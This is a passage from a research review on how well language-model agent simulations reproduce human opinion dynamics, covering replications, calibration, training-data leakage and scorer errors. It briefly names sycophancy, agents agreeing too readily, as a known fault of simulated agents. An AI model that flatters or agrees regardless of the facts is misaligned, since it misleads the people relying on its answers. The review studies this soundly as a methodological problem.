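Sarangi and colleagues tried to reproduce the simulation by Wang, Liu and colleagues in which GPT-4o-mini agents read similar opinions from their neighbours. They rebuilt it in a framework called EASE, which keeps the environment, the agents, the simulation engine and the evaluation separate so researchers can change one at a time. They ran each network five times. The table shows the change from the first day to the last.

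| Network | Variance, original | Variance, repeat | Neighbour correlation, original | Neighbour correlation, repeat | Global disagreement, original | Global disagreement, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world | +0.584 | +0.520 | +0.400 | +0.296 | −0.185 | +0.023 |
| Scale-free | +0.584 | +0.590 | +0.670 | +0.579 | −0.471 | −0.362 |
| Random | +0.936 | +0.460 | +0.486 | +0.353 | +0.164 | +0.048 |

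The scale-free network again showed all three signs of an echo chamber. Beliefs spread out, neighbours became more alike, and disagreement between neighbours fell. On the small-world network, this disagreement no longer fell, and on the random network the variance of beliefs rose only half as much as before.

As with the original figures, the gap between variance and global disagreement is the better sign of sorting. In the repeat, it widened by 0.95 on the scale-free network, 0.50 on the small-world network and 0.41 on the random network. Sorting therefore occurred on all three networks and was strongest on the scale-free one, as in the original.

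Sarangi and colleagues also reran the original team's code and got figures that differed from the published ones, so errors in rebuilding the simulation cannot fully explain the differences. The figures could also differ because the simulation is random, or because the company providing the model changed it between runs.

The separate components made it possible to test what the echo chamber depended on. It persisted when agents posted, replied and reposted on a Twitter-like platform instead of reading each other's opinions directly. It weakened when agents no longer saw their own earlier beliefs. When Qwen3.5-4B replaced GPT-4o-mini, beliefs still changed, but the correlation between neighbours ended at −0.11 instead of 0.41, so the echo chamber depended partly on the model.

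In another experiment, a software limit hid an effect. Agents seemed equally active with chronological and personalised feeds, but the program allowed only 12 actions per turn and they were already taking more than 11. With a limit of 20, Qwen3.5-4B agents took 16.9 actions with the most effective personalised feed and 15.6 with the chronological one. Both figures were implausibly high for a feed of only ten posts. When prompts told the agents to act realistically and think first, they took about two actions and the difference disappeared. A researcher who had tried only one of these settings could have reported either that personalised feeds increase activity or that they make no difference.

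### Why realistic agents are weak evidence

Few studies run such checks. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 generative social simulations and found that 15 relied entirely on subjective evidence that the agents resembled people. Sometimes researchers, online workers or other language models rated the agents as believable. In other cases, the researchers noted that the outcome resembled a familiar social pattern. None did the sensitivity analysis that Larooij and Törnberg consider necessary, and most ran their simulation only once.

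A believability test is easy to pass because people are bad at recognising machine-written text. A language model used as the judge may share the agents' faults. Studies that directly compared agents' text with human text often found clear differences, such as longer and politer answers from the agents.

Believability may also be irrelevant to the question being studied. Whether a new feed would make users less partisan depends on what they repost, whom they follow and how they react to opponents. Whether their posts sound like real tweets matters only if the feed selects posts by style. Larooij and Törnberg apply the standard of operational validity, which means that a model is accurate enough in the respects its purpose requires.

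Agent-based modelling had trouble meeting this standard long before language models. A model with many adjustable assumptions can fit almost any data, and two models of the same phenomenon may have too little in common to compare. Attempts to replicate published models usually failed, and some findings turned out to be caused by software bugs. But anyone could read the rules, and in Hegselmann and Krause's model a reader can trace step by step how two camps form. A language-model agent's behaviour depends on billions of parameters, which are much harder to interpret, and its output can differ each time. It is also far more expensive to run, which discourages researchers from repeating runs and varying settings.

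Larooij and Törnberg argue that agent-based models have earned trust in two ways. Some match detailed data, and others, like Schelling's, are simple enough that the model is itself the explanation. They doubt that language-model agents can do either. Probine and colleagues partly address this doubt by fitting equations that turn the agents' behaviour into a rule people can read, though only for one model and topic at a time. Larooij and Törnberg also think language-model agents might be used to study how stories and shared ideas shape a society, which older models could not do.

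### Heuristic checks and statistical calibration

Comparing agents with people on real data is better than judging the agents by how realistic they seem, but how researchers use the comparison also matters. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) distinguish heuristic checks from statistical calibration in *This human study did not involve human subjects*.

In a heuristic check, researchers find that agents resemble people in one setting and then use agents alone in a related one, where the resemblance may not hold. In one collection of 156 psychology and management experiments, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects from the original studies. But they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where the original studies had found none. Agreement with published findings is weak evidence that agents resemble people if the model produces effects nearly everywhere.

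Calibration keeps some people in the study and uses them to correct the agents. To estimate a population's average opinion, researchers survey a small sample of people, have agents play those same people, and have agents play a much larger sample from the same population. Then:

estimate = people's average − λ × (agents' average for the same people − agents' average for the larger sample)

Suppose 500 people average 0.10 on a scale from −1 to +1. Agents simulating them average 0.40, and agents simulating 10,000 others average 0.46. With λ, the weight given to the agents' answers, set to 1, the estimate is 0.10 − (0.40 − 0.46) = 0.16. The agents are far too favourable, but this error is in both averages and cancels out. The remaining 0.06 difference suggests that the 500 people are slightly less favourable than the wider population. The researchers choose λ to make the estimate as precise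 as possible, and λ falls towards 0 if the agents' answers carry no information.

The method protects against bias, at least in large samples, but so far it has added little precision. In one study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. In two large social surveys, the gains were at most 14%.

Calibration also fits surveys better than simulated societies, because it treats each response as independent. In a discussion among 25 agents, the agents influence one another, so the whole group counts as one observation. Calibrating an estimate of how much a discussion reduces diversity of opinion would require many groups of people discussing the same question. The studies that compared agents' opinion dynamics with people's did not do this.

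### Results the model has already read about

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about echo chambers, including research on polarisation, commentary on social media and probably some of the experiments that researchers use as tests. Agents that form an echo chamber may therefore be reproducing what the model learned from that text instead of responding to one another. Larooij and Törnberg warn that models may complete known events from memory. Hullman and colleagues argue that when a test overlaps with the training text, success on it is weak evidence about new situations.

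Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg argued in 2025 that the apparently emergent behaviour in the naming game cannot be told apart from data leakage. The game's researchers responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), agreeing that contamination is an important problem but denying that it explains their main results.

The objection is stronger against some results than others. Models that have read about coordination games could be expected to settle on a shared word, so consensus alone is weak evidence. Reading a textbook seems less likely to explain why Llama agents favour M over Q only after a particular sequence of mismatches. The objection is stronger for political sorting in simulated networks, because online text often describes it.

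Prompts can introduce the same circularity, as when Yazici and colleagues' prompts gave agents the averaging weights of the DeGroot model.

Researchers can reduce the problem by using a topic that arose after the model's training ended or a model whose training data are public, though the models that imitate people best are often commercial ones with undisclosed training data. An easier test would be to describe the design to the model and ask what will happen. If the model predicts the outcome, running the simulation may have added little.

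### Errors in the stance scorer

Most opinion simulations rely on a second model to turn text into numbers, and estimates based on those numbers can be wrong even when the model's accuracy score is high. Hullman and colleagues cite a test in which labels were 90% accurate but the resulting estimates were off by about 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

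A scorer that is fairly accurate overall can still produce a false difference between groups if its errors are related to what the researcher is studying. For example, two groups might each be evenly split on a policy. If the scorer misreads a fifth of the opponents in the first group as supporters, and a fifth of the supporters in the second as opponents, it is 90% accurate in both but puts support at 60% in the first and 40% in the second. Such errors are plausible if one group writes more bluntly or uses more irony.

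Scorer errors can also distort the measured loss of diversity. If half the agents are at −0.33 and half at +0.33, the variance is 0.11, but a scorer that exaggerates each opinion by one step, to −0.67 and +0.67, gives 0.44. Random errors also raise the measured variance, because they make identical opinions look different. Fadel and colleagues' scorer tended to exaggerate, which is one reason it was valuable that they repeated the analysis with self-declared stances.

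Calibration works well here because it only requires people to read the text, not to hold a discussion. Researchers would hand-label a random sample of answers, then subtract the scorer's average error on that sample from its average over all answers. If the scorer averages 0.50 over all answers, and on the sample it averages 0.48 while the human reader averages 0.36, its average error is 0.12 and the corrected average is 0.38. The sample has to cover every condition and round, since the error may differ between them.

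The choice of measure can affect a study's conclusion even when the scorer is perfect. When Sarangi and colleagues gave agents richer personas, the agents' vocabulary became no more varied, but their posts expressed a wider range of stances. If they had measured only vocabulary, they would have concluded that richer personas do not increase diversity.

### From older and smaller models to current ones

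Many of the best-controlled experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters or commercial models that have since been replaced. The evidence does not support a simple trend in which newer models do the same thing less crudely. Models of similar age differed widely in how often their agents changed answers without any discussion. In Yang's experiments, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 converged, while those running on three other recent models stayed far apart.

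Results also depend on model size, even within one family. When Sarangi and colleagues strictly instructed agents to behave realistically, the choice of feed no longer made a significant difference to Qwen3.5-4B agents. Qwen3.5-9B agents still took 16.2 actions with the most effective personalised feed and 13.0 with the chronological one. Testing only the smaller model would have suggested that realistic agents ignore recommendations.

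More capable models are not necessarily better stand-ins for people. A capable model may hold a role more firmly, which could preserve disagreement, or recognise falsehoods more readily, which could eliminate it. Companies train their models to be helpful and agreeable, qualities that have little to do with how people argue. A finding about a small model is good evidence about that model and a reason to test others. A general claim such as "language-model agents polarise" should be based on results from several developers' models and include a date.

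### The case for simulations

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, accept most of these criticisms but think the problems are tractable. The five they name are too little diversity, bias about particular groups, sycophancy, human-like answers from processes unlike human thought, and poor performance outside familiar settings. They argue that most studies have used only a fraction of the available remedies, which include giving the model much more information about each person, training models on social science data, and asking the model to predict a person's answer as an expert would instead of playing the person.

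The strongest evidence for simulating people with language models is a test on 70 preregistered experiments with representative US samples. GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in the average effects, after adjustment for measurement error. This accuracy is hard to dismiss as superficial resemblance to human behavior, and the test included unpublished studies that are unlikely to be in the model's training data.

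But this evidence concerns people who respond to a message or question on their own. In a simulated society, each agent's answer becomes part of another agent's prompt, and small errors can grow over many rounds, as the Prisoner's Dilemma results suggest. Predicting average effects well also doesn't show that the agents differ from one another as people do. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* found too little variation on most outcomes, even with detailed personas.

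Defenders and critics of simulations nearly agree on using them for exploratory work. Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations now for pilot and exploratory studies, where missing an interesting possibility can be worse than a false alarm. Hullman and colleagues describe a similar approach, where researchers simulate many designs and test the promising ones on people.

In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements, using models from the Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The simulated people talked to each other and, in some versions, to an AI assistant that agreed with them, disagreed or stayed neutral. A neutral assistant had a stronger effect in groups of similar people than in mixed ones. Grisold and Schneider offer this as a hypothesis for later studies, not as a finding about people.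 An experiment with real discussion groups could test it.

Using a simulation to generate hypotheses also carries risk. It is useful as a filter only if it rejects false hypotheses at a higher rate than true ones. If 10 of 100 hypotheses were true, and a simulation supported 81% of the true ones and 83% of the false ones, the highest rates reported for the collection of 156 experiments, it would support about 8 true hypotheses and 75 false ones. A supported hypothesis would then be no more likely to be true than one picked at random. The two rates are maxima and may come from different models, so any single model may do better or worse.

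*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that claims should not go beyond what models can support, and points to the "average persona", the tendency of agents to behave too much alike. This tendency is a nuisance in a study of how cooperation spreads, but it is a bigger problem in a study of how opinions converge, because it looks exactly like the result. A simulated town whose residents come to agree is therefore poor evidence about real towns. It can be good evidence about a group of AI agents working together, because the agents themselves are then the subject and do not have to resemble people.

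### What a sound study would report

A careful study of opinion dynamics would make the following information available.

- **The claim and its subject.** The researchers say whether the claim is about a particular model, AI agents in general or people, and write down before the main runs what result would count against it.
- **Everything needed to repeat the runs**, including the exact model versions, dates, temperature, full prompts, memory rules and limits on actions.
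- **Variation between runs.** A hundred agents in one discussion are one observation, so each condition needs repeated runs. Where the network matters, it also needs several different networks.
- **The change without conversation**, from solo runs with the same prompts.
- **A second model and a reversed question.** These help to separate the effect of the discussion from the model's default opinion and from its habit of agreeing.
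- **At least one change that should not matter**, such as the layout of the personas. If it moves the result as much as the factor under study, the study has not yet isolated that factor.
- **Hand-labelled answers** from each condition, with the direction of the scorer's errors as well as their number.
- **Data on people for the outcome in the claim.** A study about changes of mind needs data on how individuals change their minds, and a match in the final network is no substitute.
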